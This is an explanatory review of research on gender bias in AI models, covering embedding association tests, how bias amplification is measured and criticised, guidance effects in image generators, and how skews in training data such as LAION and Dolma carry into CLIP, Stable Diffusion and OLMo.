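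Few researchers now rely on this test to judge a language model. Modern models give a word different numbers in each sentence, so "nurse" no longer has a single list of numbers to compare. The scores also predict a model's behavior poorly. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025), like earlier work, found no correlation between embedding scores and measures of behavior. Researchers now tend to examine what models write and, where the corpus is open, count words in it. *Rewriting History* (2025), for example, finds pronouns near professions in the training text and swaps them to see how the model changes. Association tests are still common for models that match images with text, and Ghate and colleagues used them to compare 131 CLIP models.

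### "People" and "men" in Common Crawl

Bailey and colleagues tested whether writers treat men as the default kind of person, using embeddings trained on a May 2017 snapshot of Common Crawl with more than 630 billion words. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women.

The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average difference in similarity was only 0.017, but this is a medium-sized effect (0.465) relative to how much the words vary. The team found smaller differences in the same direction for personality traits and for verbs that describe what people do. The results held with a different embedding method and after the team removed words such as "he" and "man", which can refer to people in general.

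Bailey and colleagues also considered whether men simply appear more often on the web. They report that the words for men in their corpus were not significantly more frequent than those for women. This is compatible with the 1.8 ratio for pronouns in *ROBBIE*, because a test across some 70 words of very different frequency can easily miss a large imbalance in "he" and "she". Their better argument is that greater frequency makes a word's embedding more accurate but doesn't by itself move it toward "people".

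Men may also have written more of the text. The bias was about as strong in a corpus of medical research and clinical notes, where men probably wrote an even larger share. Male authorship alone is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the team did not know who wrote the text in either corpus.

### The age and gender result in the Nature study

Guilbeault and colleagues adapted the same approach to test whether online text links women with youth. They placed the 3,495 categories of people from their image searches, including "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales inside GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model.

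1. They wrote 50 sentences for a female pole and 50 matching ones for a male pole, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy".
2. They compared each category's embedding with both poles and took the difference, which gave its position from female to male.
3. They did the same with 50 pairs of sentences about young and old people.
4. They rescaled both sets of positions to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation.

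For older models that give each word a single embedding, the words "child", "teenager" and "adolescent" defined youth instead, and "adult", "senior" and "elder" defined age.

In GPT-2 Large, the more male a category's associations were, the older they tended to be, with a correlation of 0.87. The same pattern appeared in eight other models, with training data from 2013 to 2023.

In the image results, women looked younger than men even in searches for the same list of categories. The text result instead compares categories with each other, so it shows that roles associated with women are also associated with youth. If a corpus described most interns as women and most chairmen as men, the correlation could be very high even if the text never described women as younger than men in the same role.

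The scales may also measure something other than age. "Senior" describes rank as well as years, and "elder" is a position in some churches, so part of the correlation could reflect a link between men and authority. The word "child" could make nannies appear young on the scale because they look after children. Some category names, such as "chairman", also contain the word "man".

Guilbeault and colleagues found that the result held with longer word lists, with different sentences for the gender poles, and after they accounted for how common each category's name is and how many meanings it has. They also report that the associations help predict the real ages of women and men in different occupations. That suggests the age scale captures age to some extent, but it also means the associations are partly accurate, which is in tension with the claim that they distort reality.

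These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or a few badly chosen words. They do less to separate age from rank or childcare, because the longer lists still contain "senior" and "elder", and add "baby" and "infant". The eight repeats don't solve this problem if they use the same kind of scale.

The evidence about the training text is also indirect, since a model's associations depend on how it learned as well as on what it read. GPT-2's text came largely from pages linked on Reddit, whose users are mostly men, and current models learn from much larger and more varied corpora. (The article calls GPT-2 Large OpenAI's largest open model, but GPT-2 XL has about twice as many parameters.)

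A more direct test would search an open corpus for stated ages, as in "the 43-year-old judge", and compare the ages given for women and men in the same occupation. The article reports no such count. Counting age words would not be enough, because they often describe things rather than people. *ROBBIE* found "old" in 14.5% of Common Crawl documents but "elderly" in only 1%.

### Flaws in text benchmarks

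Some benchmarks test coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2018 that in OntoNotes, a standard collection for this task, over 80% of the people or things that gendered pronouns refer to are male. That mix can hide poor results for female pronouns, just as a skewed face benchmark can hide errors on darker-skinned women. GAP, a set of ambiguous pronouns released the same year, has equal numbers of female and male examples. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system links pronouns to jobs by stereotype.

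StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test language models with sets of similar sentences, some stereotyped and some not, and record which ones the model assigns higher probability. Blodgett and colleagues examined both in 2021, along with WinoBias and Winogender. They found that the benchmarks often did not make clear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions. *ROBBIE* also cites later criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

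Suppose a test for gender bias compares how a model scores "Women can't park" and "Men can park". The sentences differ in both gender and what they claim, so the model might score the second higher because positive statements are more common. Even if only the pronoun changes, the model may score the sentence with "he" higher because "he" appeared more often in its training data. A fair test would have to separate that general preference from a stereotype about parking.

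Benchmarks also cover some languages and places far better than others. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) took 600 conversations from a public collection of chatbot use and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. *FineWeb-CLaR* found no benchmark for 21% of the combinations of region and cultural topic it examined, though its web corpora contained text on all of them.

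## Measuring whether a model amplifies its data, and why it does

The first well-known case of amplification involved pictures of people cooking. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on imSitu, a collection of web pictures labeled with the activity and who is doing it. In the training pictures, 67% of the cooks were women and 33% were men, a gap of 34 percentage points. When the model labeled new pictures, 84% of the cooks in its labels were women and 16% were men, a gap of 68 points.

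Cooking was an unusually clear case. Across all 212 activities, amplification averaged 5.0 points, and only 46% of the activities showed any. It averaged 7.2 points for activities in which more than 70% of the people were of one gender. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, amplification averaged 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object.

### The 2017 formula and its faults

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues calculate a group's share and then compare the model's labels with the training labels:

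share = pictures of the activity with that group / pictures of the activity with any group

amplification = share in the model's labels − share in the training labels

For women and cooking, this gives 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The formula counts a group only if it has more than an equal share of an activity, which is more than half when there are two groups. The final score is the average over all activities.

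Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this formula can pick the wrong group and that it mixes up two different kinds of error. One set of their counts, with cooking as the activity, shows both faults:

| | Cooking | Not cooking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Two thirds of the women in the collection are cooking, but only one third of the men are. A model could therefore learn to associate cooking with women, even though most of the cooks are men. Men are the majority of cooks only because they make up three quarters of the collection.

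Two hypothetical models make different errors on pictures with the same mix. Model A recognizes gender perfectly but labels every woman as cooking and every man as not cooking. Model B recognizes cooking perfectly but labels every cook as a woman and everyone else as a man.

The 2017 formula uses men's share of the cooks, 30 out of 50 (0.6), because it is above one half. Neither model labels anyone as a man who is cooking, so this share falls to 0 and both models score −0.6. Both models have made the link between women and cooking as strong as it can be, yet the score looks like a large reduction in bias.

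Wang and Russakovsky's measure has two parts, one for each direction of error:

gender → task = P(model predicts cooking | woman) − P(cooking | woman)

task → gender = P(model predicts woman | cooking) − P(woman | cooking)

The vertical bar means "given". The first line gives how often the model predicts cooking when the person is actually a woman, and the second gives how often it predicts a woman when the person is actually cooking. The measure links a group with an activity if the two appear together more often than expected by chance, the same comparison used in pointwise mutual information. Here, 17% of the pictures show women cooking, compared with about 10% expected by chance. For combinations that are rarer than chance, such as men cooking, the measure reverses the sign, so a positive score always means a stronger link. It then averages over all combinations.

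| | 2017 formula | Gender → task | Task → gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.60 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Model B | −0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |

With Model A, the share of women labeled as cooking rises from 0.67 to 1, and the share of men falls from 0.33 to 0. With Model B, the share of real cooks labeled as women rises from 0.40 to 1. Fixing Model A requires making it better at recognizing cooking, but Model B's developer could simply stop predicting gender, which Wang and Russakovsky argue few applications need.

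### A second look at the 2017 results

Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO, where men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 formula treated ovens as a male object. When the model linked ovens more closely to women, the formula counted this as a 0.10 reduction in bias.

The 2017 formula showed amplification for keyboards, with men's share rising from 70% to 83% in the model's predictions. The model labeled the person as a man too often when a keyboard was present, in 78% of those pictures compared with the true 70%. It did not overpredict keyboards in pictures of men, where it detected them 0.20% of the time, less than the true 0.32%.

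Part of the amplification measured on COCO came from a badly chosen cut-off. The model labeled 75.6% of the people as men, when only 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the totals matched, and the average amplification dropped from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining. This seriously weakens the COCO result, but it doesn't settle the cooking result, which came from a different collection. There can also be large changes for individual objects even when the average is near zero.

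*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) describes a trained model in which one link grew by 0.61 and another shrank by 0.60, so the average change was almost zero and hid both. The paper also shows that measures of single traits miss combinations. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each lean male, but people unloading things indoors are mostly women, often with laundry or dishes. The paper's own measure ignores the sign of each change so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. It catches more changes, but it also counts a reduction in bias as an increase.

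A model's amplification score depends as much on the baseline as on the formula. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about jobs, and scored how strongly the job influenced the model's choice of "he" or "she". The score was 0.137 against equal shares, −0.125 against US workforce figures and 0.037 against Wikipedia, the only one of the three baselines taken from the model's training data.

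Retraining the same model from a different random start can also change its amplification considerably while barely changing its accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky checked 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported results without error bars.

### Forced single answers

Choosing the likelier label every time maximizes a model's accuracy, but it can also amplify a skew in the data. Suppose a model must give one label to each of 100 blurred pictures. Each picture has a 60% chance of showing a woman, and the model estimates this chance correctly. If it answers "woman" every time, it will be right about 60 times, but 100% of its labels will be "woman". If it instead answers "woman" at random 60% of the time, its labels will match the real mix, but it will be right only about 52 times (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

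Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured how much this matters, using imSitu and the same type of model as in 2017. Amplification averaged 9.7 points in the model's final answers but only 3.2 points in the probabilities behind them. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove that smaller amount, the final answers still showed 6.7 points. So about two thirds of the amplification came from having to choose. (Zhao and colleagues had reported an average of 5.0 points for imSitu, so the size of the effect also depends on the details of the experiment.)

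The other third is harder to explain, because training rewards probabilities that match the data. Jia and colleagues noticed that the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted, or learned patterns in its training pictures that don't hold for new ones. They suspect overfitting is a main cause, but they didn't test it separately.

Language models involve a similar choice at every word. If a model gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%, software that always takes the most likely word will write "he" every time. Most chatbots instead pick words at random according to their probabilities, but their makers can make the likely words even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 and the model writes "he" 90% of the time.

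### Easy cues

A model can also amplify a skew because gender is easier to recognize than what the model is meant to recognize. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested this with artificial groups, which let them control the skew exactly. They took small pictures of 100 kinds of objects and animals, split the kinds at random into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one version, they inverted 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. They then trained a network to tell the classes apart. Inversion stood in for gender because it hinted at a picture's class but had nothing to do with the task.

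Inversion was also an easy cue to detect, since a separate network could spot inverted pictures 96% of the time. A network that relied only on inversion would be right 80% of the time, but it would put 100% of inverted pictures in the second class, when only 80% belong there.

Early in training, the networks did well on pictures that fitted the pattern and badly on the rest, and amplification was high. It fell as they learned to recognize the objects, then rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the task and the objects the hint, the networks instead weakened the skew early in training.

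In another test, the researchers blended two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. They found amplification only when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

This may explain the cooking result. It is often easier to see that a person is a woman than to tell cooking apart from hundreds of other activities, and Jia and colleagues' model got only 23% of its answers right. The same explanation could apply to the keyboards. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a pair of hands, the keyboard is easier to recognize than the person's gender.

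### Model size, regularization and label noise

Hall and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. The smallest networks amplified the skew strongly, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy cue. Medium-sized networks amplified it least, and amplification rose again in the largest ones. Those could use both kinds of information and may have become overconfident.

Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, similarly increased amplification when it was too strong or too weak. The penalty that minimized amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may get more amplification than necessary. More training data usually reduced amplification. These experiments had only two classes and two artificial groups, so they identify possible causes but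 can't show how large the effects would be for gender in web pictures.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified neural network. They define bias differently, as a gap between two groups in the size of the model's errors. Their main formula compares one model trained on both groups with two separate models, each trained on one group:

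amplification ratio = error gap with one shared model / error gap with separate models

Suppose models trained separately on each group have errors of 10 for men and 14 for women, and a model trained on both groups has errors of 9 and 17. The gap grows from 4 to 8, a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 means that training on the groups together widened the gap, which can happen even when both groups have the same number of examples.

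The theory predicts how the ratio depends on the model:

- In models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, the ratio is generally above 1. It rises with longer training or weaker regularization.
- In models with fewer parameters than examples, it is generally below 1.
- With very strong regularization or very short training, it stays close to 1 in both cases.

Subramonian and colleagues suggest that large models find shortcuts that work better for one group than for the other.

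Wrong labels in the training data, known as label noise, can push the ratio the other way. The team trained networks on handwritten digits colored red or green at random, after changing 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% on green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. Training one network on both colors nearly eliminated this gap, because the network learned from the red digits the shapes that the green labels obscured.

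The theory assumes a linear model (one that only adds up weighted inputs) and data that roughly follow a bell curve, so it shows what can happen but doesn't predict what CLIP or a chatbot will do. Its advice on training time and Hall and colleagues' results seem to conflict, but both can be right because they use different measures. Hall and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a class to each group, and found the most amplification early in training. The theory compares the groups' errors, and puts the ratio near 1 at that stage. A developer who stops training early could therefore improve one measure and worsen the other.

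### Guidance in image generators

Diffusion models sample images at random instead of choosing the most likely one, so having to pick a single answer can't explain amplification in them. In their simplest form, they hardly amplify bias. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators that take no prompts on celebrity faces and fashion photographs, then compared how often each visible trait appeared in the training and generated images. For clear-cut traits, the average change was 0.71 percentage points for the faces and 0.98 for the fashion photographs. For traits that come in degrees, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points.

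The larger changes may result partly from how the traits are measured. When a trait comes in degrees, many pictures lie close to the classifier's cut-off, so a slight change in the pictures can move many of them across it. These averages also ignore the direction of each change, so they include reductions in skew.

Commercial image generators add a step called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two:

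guided estimate = unprompted estimate + w × (prompted estimate − unprompted estimate)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the result is the prompted estimate. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer open generator. Higher values give pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

If gender were the only thing that differed between pictures, and the software worked perfectly, guidance would change the odds of a man as follows:

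guided odds = unprompted odds × (prompted odds / unprompted odds)^w

Suppose a model produces equal numbers of women and men without a prompt, and 60% men with a particular prompt but no guidance. The odds that a picture shows a man are 1 without the prompt and 60/40, or 1.5, with it. With guidance at w = 7.5, the odds become 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, so about 95% of the pictures show men.

The result also depends on what the model draws without a prompt:

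| Men without a prompt | Men with the prompt, w = 1 | Men with the prompt, w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 40% | 60% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 93% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

When the unprompted model produces more women than men, as in the last three rows, guidance shifts even an evenly split job toward men. The shift depends on how the prompted pictures differ from the unprompted ones, and pictures of an evenly split job include a larger share of men.

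Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real generators in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, requesting faces of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales per model. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an average occupation varied by 15.9 points between scales of 1 and 5. This change is substantial but much smaller than in the idealized case. Real pictures differ in many ways besides gender, and guidance only approximates the formula above.

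To see which gender benefits, the team compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations with four wordings of the prompt each. They checked how often guidance increased the share of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the US:

| | SD3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: more men with high guidance | 75.0% of cases | 96.2% of cases |
| Mostly female jobs: more women with high guidance | 70.8% of cases | 39.6% of cases |
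| Average increase in men, where there was one | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average increase in women, where there was one | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The percentages imply 52 cases for mostly male jobs and 48 for mostly female ones. On SD3, the counts are 39 of 52 and 34 of 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. On FLUX.2, they are 50 of 52 and 19 of 48, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

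Kim and colleagues trace this imbalance to the unprompted model's tendency to generate more women than men. Guidance left the gender mix unchanged only for prompts that already gave about 61% women on SD3 or 63% on FLUX.2. When prompts gave a smaller share of women, guidance increased the share of men. A female-leaning unprompted model would produce this pattern, because in the formula the mix stays the same when the prompted and unprompted shares are equal.

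They tested the explanation by shifting the empty prompt toward men. The balance point moved to 52% on SD3 and 50% on FLUX.2. The difference in strength between the push toward men and the push toward women shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 on SD3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. The empty prompt's female lean therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference on SD3 but less than half of it on FLUX.2. The study compares guidance settings with each other, not with training pictures, so it shows what guidance adds but not how far the final output is from the data.

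In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) made bias stronger or weaker by changing only how the software generates pictures from an already trained model. They worked with small test collections and with Stable Diffusion. They hypothesize that adding fresh random noise during generation leads to rarer kinds of pictures and so reduces bias. Two research teams using different generation settings could therefore disagree about whether the same model amplifies its data.

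### Unmatched prompts and captions

The strongest challenge to claims of amplification comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the training pictures in LAION. Using a version of the 2017 formula, they measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures were. They first found an average amplification of 12.57 points. But about 60% of the training captions indicated the person's gender, for example with a name or the word "woman", while the prompts never did.

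The difference matters because people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures. If we remove every caption that states a gender, about 5.6 women and 57.7 men remain out of every 100 mechanics, so women's share falls to about 9%. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions. If a model copied them perfectly, women would make up about 9% of the mechanics it drew, and it would seem to have halved their share.

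A word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. In LAION, "president" often refers to the head of a company or a club, but a prompt for "a president" produced pictures of people who looked like national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected, for each occupation, the 500 captions most similar to the prompt. In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts.

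| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Short prompts, captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Short prompts, captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Short prompts, similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 points |
| Training captions as prompts, only those that don't state a gender | 2.05 points |
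| Training captions as prompts, all of them | 0.68 points |

Matching the text removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification with short prompts and nearly all of it with real captions. But the 0.68 figure understates the model's tendency to amplify, because the model almost always draws a woman when a caption says "woman", which leaves little room for amplification. The 2.05 figure is a fairer test.

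This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly copies the gender mix of comparable training pictures. It also casts doubt on any study that compares short prompts with everything in a dataset that mentions the same job. Friedrich and colleagues (2023) had reported amplification in Stable Diffusion after choosing training pictures by their similarity to the prompt, but that method doesn't exclude pictures whose captions state a gender.

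### What remains after matching

The remaining 4.35 points are an average over four prompts, and the results varied widely. Amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation, too little to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" them. Two of the four prompts still showed clear amplification after both corrections, and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain it.

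Individual occupations vary even more. The 10% share of women among generated engineers matches their share in the training pictures whose captions didn't state a gender, but the detailed results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show a share near 10% for only one of the four prompts. With the other three, fewer than 2% of the engineers were women. Women were 13% of the managers in the training pictures, but their share rose to 43% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the prompt placed the manager "at work".

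The average also leaves out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training pictures and the generated ones. Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training pictures but at most 18% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. Among authors, the share of women rose from 43% to between 53% and 84%. Seshadri and colleagues excluded these cases because a reversed skew doesn't fit their definition of amplification. As a result, the average understates how far the model departs from its training data. Closer matching of captions might explain some of these reversals too.

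Guidance may also have more effect on short prompts than the caption test can show. Suppose 100 captions don't state a gender, but 60 contain clues, such as a beard, that make a man 95% likely, and the other 40 contain clues that make a woman 95% likely. Without guidance, 59% of the pictures would show men. Strong guidance would make each caption's more likely gender almost certain, but the overall share of men would rise only to about 60%. For a single short prompt with no clues and the same 59% starting point, the share could rise to more than 90% in the idealized formula. Real captions contain clues that most users leave out, so a model can match its data when given captions and still amplify the skew when someone types "a photo of an engineer".

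## Tracing a model's bias back to its training data

Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) wrote that algorithmic bias "typically arises from contaminated training data". Sara Hooker (2021) had already argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that this common view is incomplete, because developers' design choices can also cause bias or make it worse.

### The case for data and the case for design

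A network has no stereotypes before training. It can link nurses with women only if something in its training data does, and training rewards it for matching the proportions in that data. Seshadri and colleagues made the closest comparison of an image generator with its training images, and their results fit this account. Stable Diffusion's average amplification of bias nearly disappeared when they used real captions as prompts.

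Hooker argues that two models trained on the same data can differ in how they treat people. One of her examples is the length of training. A network tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. The noise can obscure a pattern that appears in 50 records while barely affecting one that appears in 5,000.

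In both examples the group suffers because the dataset contains few of its members, so design and data act together. The examples concern how often a model is wrong about a group, while Guilbeault and colleagues study what a model associates with a group. Design affects these associations too. When Kim and colleagues changed only the guidance scale in FLUX.2, the share of women shown in an occupation changed by about 16 percentage points on average.

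Hooker also doubts that developers can fix bias through data alone. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would need to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. In LAION-400M, a classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the people, so the race labels are incomplete. Even with perfect labels, a model can use a substitute, such as a first name in place of gender. This is a good argument against relying on data fixes, but it doesn't show that bias starts somewhere other than the data.

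Asking what share of the bias comes from data has no general answer, as an invented example shows:

| Women among the engineers a model draws | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures with 40% women | 40% | 20% |
| Training pictures with 50% women | 50% | 50% |

Switching to the balanced pictures adds 10 points under weak guidance and 30 under strong guidance. Strengthening the guidance removes 20 points with the skewed pictures and none with the balanced ones. If a study varies the data much more than the design, the data will appear to matter most, and vice versa.

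Researchers have three main ways to connect a model's bias to its data:

| Evidence | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Check whether the output is most skewed where the data is most skewed | Something else may have shaped both |
| Comparison | Compare models that learned from different datasets | The models usually differ in other ways too |
| Controlled retraining | Change the data and train again with everything else the same | It is expensive, so the models are usually small |

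### From LAION-400M to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest test of correlation, using their gender labels for LAION-400M. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from Guilbeault and colleagues' earlier study of image searches, and another 356 words, many of them more general, from a second list. Every word appeared at least 100 times in the dataset.

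For each word, the team found the captions containing it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. The data's score for that word was the share of these pictures that showed women.

CLIP doesn't draw anything, so its score came from how well the word matched pictures of each gender:

CLIP score = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

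If "sailor" had an average similarity of 0.20 to the women and 0.23 to the men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, its score would be −1.5. For Stable Diffusion, the team generated pictures from the prompt "A picture of a ..." until it had 100 that each showed exactly one person of clear gender, or had made 500 attempts. The score was the share of these pictures that showed a woman.

The team then drew the best-fitting straight line through the points, each of which represents a word, and calculated R², which measures how closely the points follow the line. An R² of 0.64 means that using the line to predict Stable Diffusion's share of women for each word gives a total squared error 64% lower than guessing the overall average every time.

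For CLIP, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Results were similar across 12 CLIP models, and using a curve instead of a straight line improved the fit by only one to three points. Too few captions paired these words with people who weren't White to draw a conclusion about race.

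### Why "60 to 70% predicted" does not mean caused

Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results by writing that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the models. This does not show that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data, or that the rest comes from the model.

The same culture shapes most web datasets, so LAION-400M's scores would probably also predict the bias of a model that wasn't trained on it. Stable Diffusion is nearly such a model. It was trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet the LAION-400M scores predict its bias about as well as CLIP's. CLIP's bias could also explain part of the match between the scores and the models' bias, because LAION's images were filtered using CLIP and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

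Some of the unexplained 30 to 40% is noise. If a model draws women half the time for some word, a sample of 100 pictures has a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of it comes from the data in ways the count misses. For example, a caption about the cartoon heroine Sailor Moon counts toward "sailor". According to the study, bias can also spread between words. If "medic" often appears with "soldier", and "soldier" with pictures of men, a model may link medics with men more strongly than the count for "medic" alone would suggest.

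R² also depends on which words are tested. It was lower for the list with more general words, many of which often describe things other than people. A list that ran from extremely male jobs to extremely female ones would raise R² without any change in the model.

Nor can R² reveal amplification. Suppose that a model's share of women follows this rule exactly:

output = 0.5 + 1.5 × (data − 0.5)

Every point lies on a straight line, so R² is 1, the highest possible value. But the model moves every share half as far again from an even split. Two other invented models also have an R² of 1:

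| Women in the data | Model that follows the rule above | Same rule with 0.5 in place of 1.5 | Model that always draws 15 points fewer women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 40% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 95% | 65% | 65% |

The first model amplifies the skew, the second shrinks it, and the third under-represents women in every job. A researcher needs the slope and height of the line to tell them apart. Researchers can make this distinction for Stable Diffusion, because both of its scores are shares of women, but not for CLIP, because a difference in similarity has no natural counterpart in the data.

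### From Dolma to OLMo

Text offers a better chance to trace bias, because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published both its OLMo language models and their training text. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler and colleagues compared gendered words near 220 occupations in Dolma, the first OLMo model's training text, with what that model wrote about the same occupations. For each occupation, they combined 23 prompts with four settings for how the model picks words, and collected 50 answers per combination. Three versions of the model produced more than 3 million answers in total. The researchers kept only those whose gendered words were all male or all female.

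| Version of OLMo 7B | Women's share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 8.5 points lower |
| After learning from example answers | 10.5 points higher |
| After also learning from preferred and rejected answers | 27.1 points higher |

Across occupations, the share of women in the base model's outputs correlated strongly with the share in its training data, Dolma, whatever the prompt or setting. The correlation was only moderate to low for the two later versions of the model.

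Part of the 8.5-point drop that Thaler and colleagues describe as amplification may come from how they counted. They counted words in Dolma but whole answers in the model's output. Suppose that 80 of 100 texts are about men and 20 are about women, and that one in ten gendered words in each text refers to someone of the other gender, such as a spouse. Women then account for 26% of the gendered words (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%) but only 20% of the texts. A model that copied these texts perfectly would seem to have cut women's share by 6 points.

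The large rise after post-training needs a different explanation, because the example answers also leaned male. In those answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, which is more balanced than in Dolma.

The preference data leaned male overall but may still have pushed the model toward women. In this stage, the model sees two answers to the same question and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer has a female surgeon and the rejected one has a male surgeon, that pair pushes the model toward women, however many men appear in the rest of the dataset. The preferred answers had an average gender imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for the rejected ones. Both sets leaned male, but the difference favored women. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this raised women's share, though they didn't retrain the model without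 those pairs to find out.

### The OLMo 3 stories

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through four checkpoints, or saved versions: the base model and one after each of three stages of post-training. The first stage trained the model on example answers, the second on preferred and rejected answers, and the third on tasks that software can mark as right or wrong.

Each version wrote short stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at four temperatures. The prompts for half of the 19,200 stories stated the worker's gender. The other prompts left it open, and a second language model labeled the worker's gender in each resulting story. When tested on the stories with a stated gender, this labeling was correct 90.5% of the time.

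| Version | Odds of a woman compared with the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds here are the chance that the model writes about a woman divided by the chance that it writes about a man, so the same multiplier changes women's share by different amounts for different jobs. Multiplying the base model's odds by 3.14 would raise women's share to 76% if it started at 50%, and to 26% if it started at 10%.

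The intervals overlap heavily, so the jump after the first stage is much better established than the two later rises. But that jump mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description and the opening words of a story to continue, whereas they told the later versions to write a story. Thaler and colleagues' first comparison has the same flaw.

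The later versions were all given the same prompts, so prompts can't explain the differences between them. In the first OLMo, women's share rose by another 16.6 percentage points when the model learned from preferred and rejected answers. In OLMo 3, the odds of a woman rose by about 36% from the first stage of post-training to the last, though part of that rise may be due to chance. This is good evidence that post-training can shift a model toward women, but the exact size of the shift in OLMo 3 is uncertain.

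The 7.7% surplus of female words in the first stage's examples doesn't explain the jump either. If the model had simply reproduced it, the odds of a woman would be about 1.08 to 1, and the mostly male mentions of the 15 occupations should have pushed the odds toward men. Gadhia and colleagues did not count gendered words in the data for the two later stages.

When a prompt stated the gender, post-training increased the variety of content more in stories about men than in stories about women. Variety, measured by the distance between the stories' embeddings, rose by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations for men, depending on the stage. For women, it rose by 0.27 after the first stage and by too little to distinguish from zero after later stages. A model can therefore write about more women and still describe them more uniformly than men.

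### What remains of the simple account

The first OLMo's base model learned from web text with too few women and writes about too few women, which fits a simple account of inherited bias well. The finished versions also started from a corpus with too few women, but they over-represent women in most jobs, the opposite of what simple inheritance would produce.
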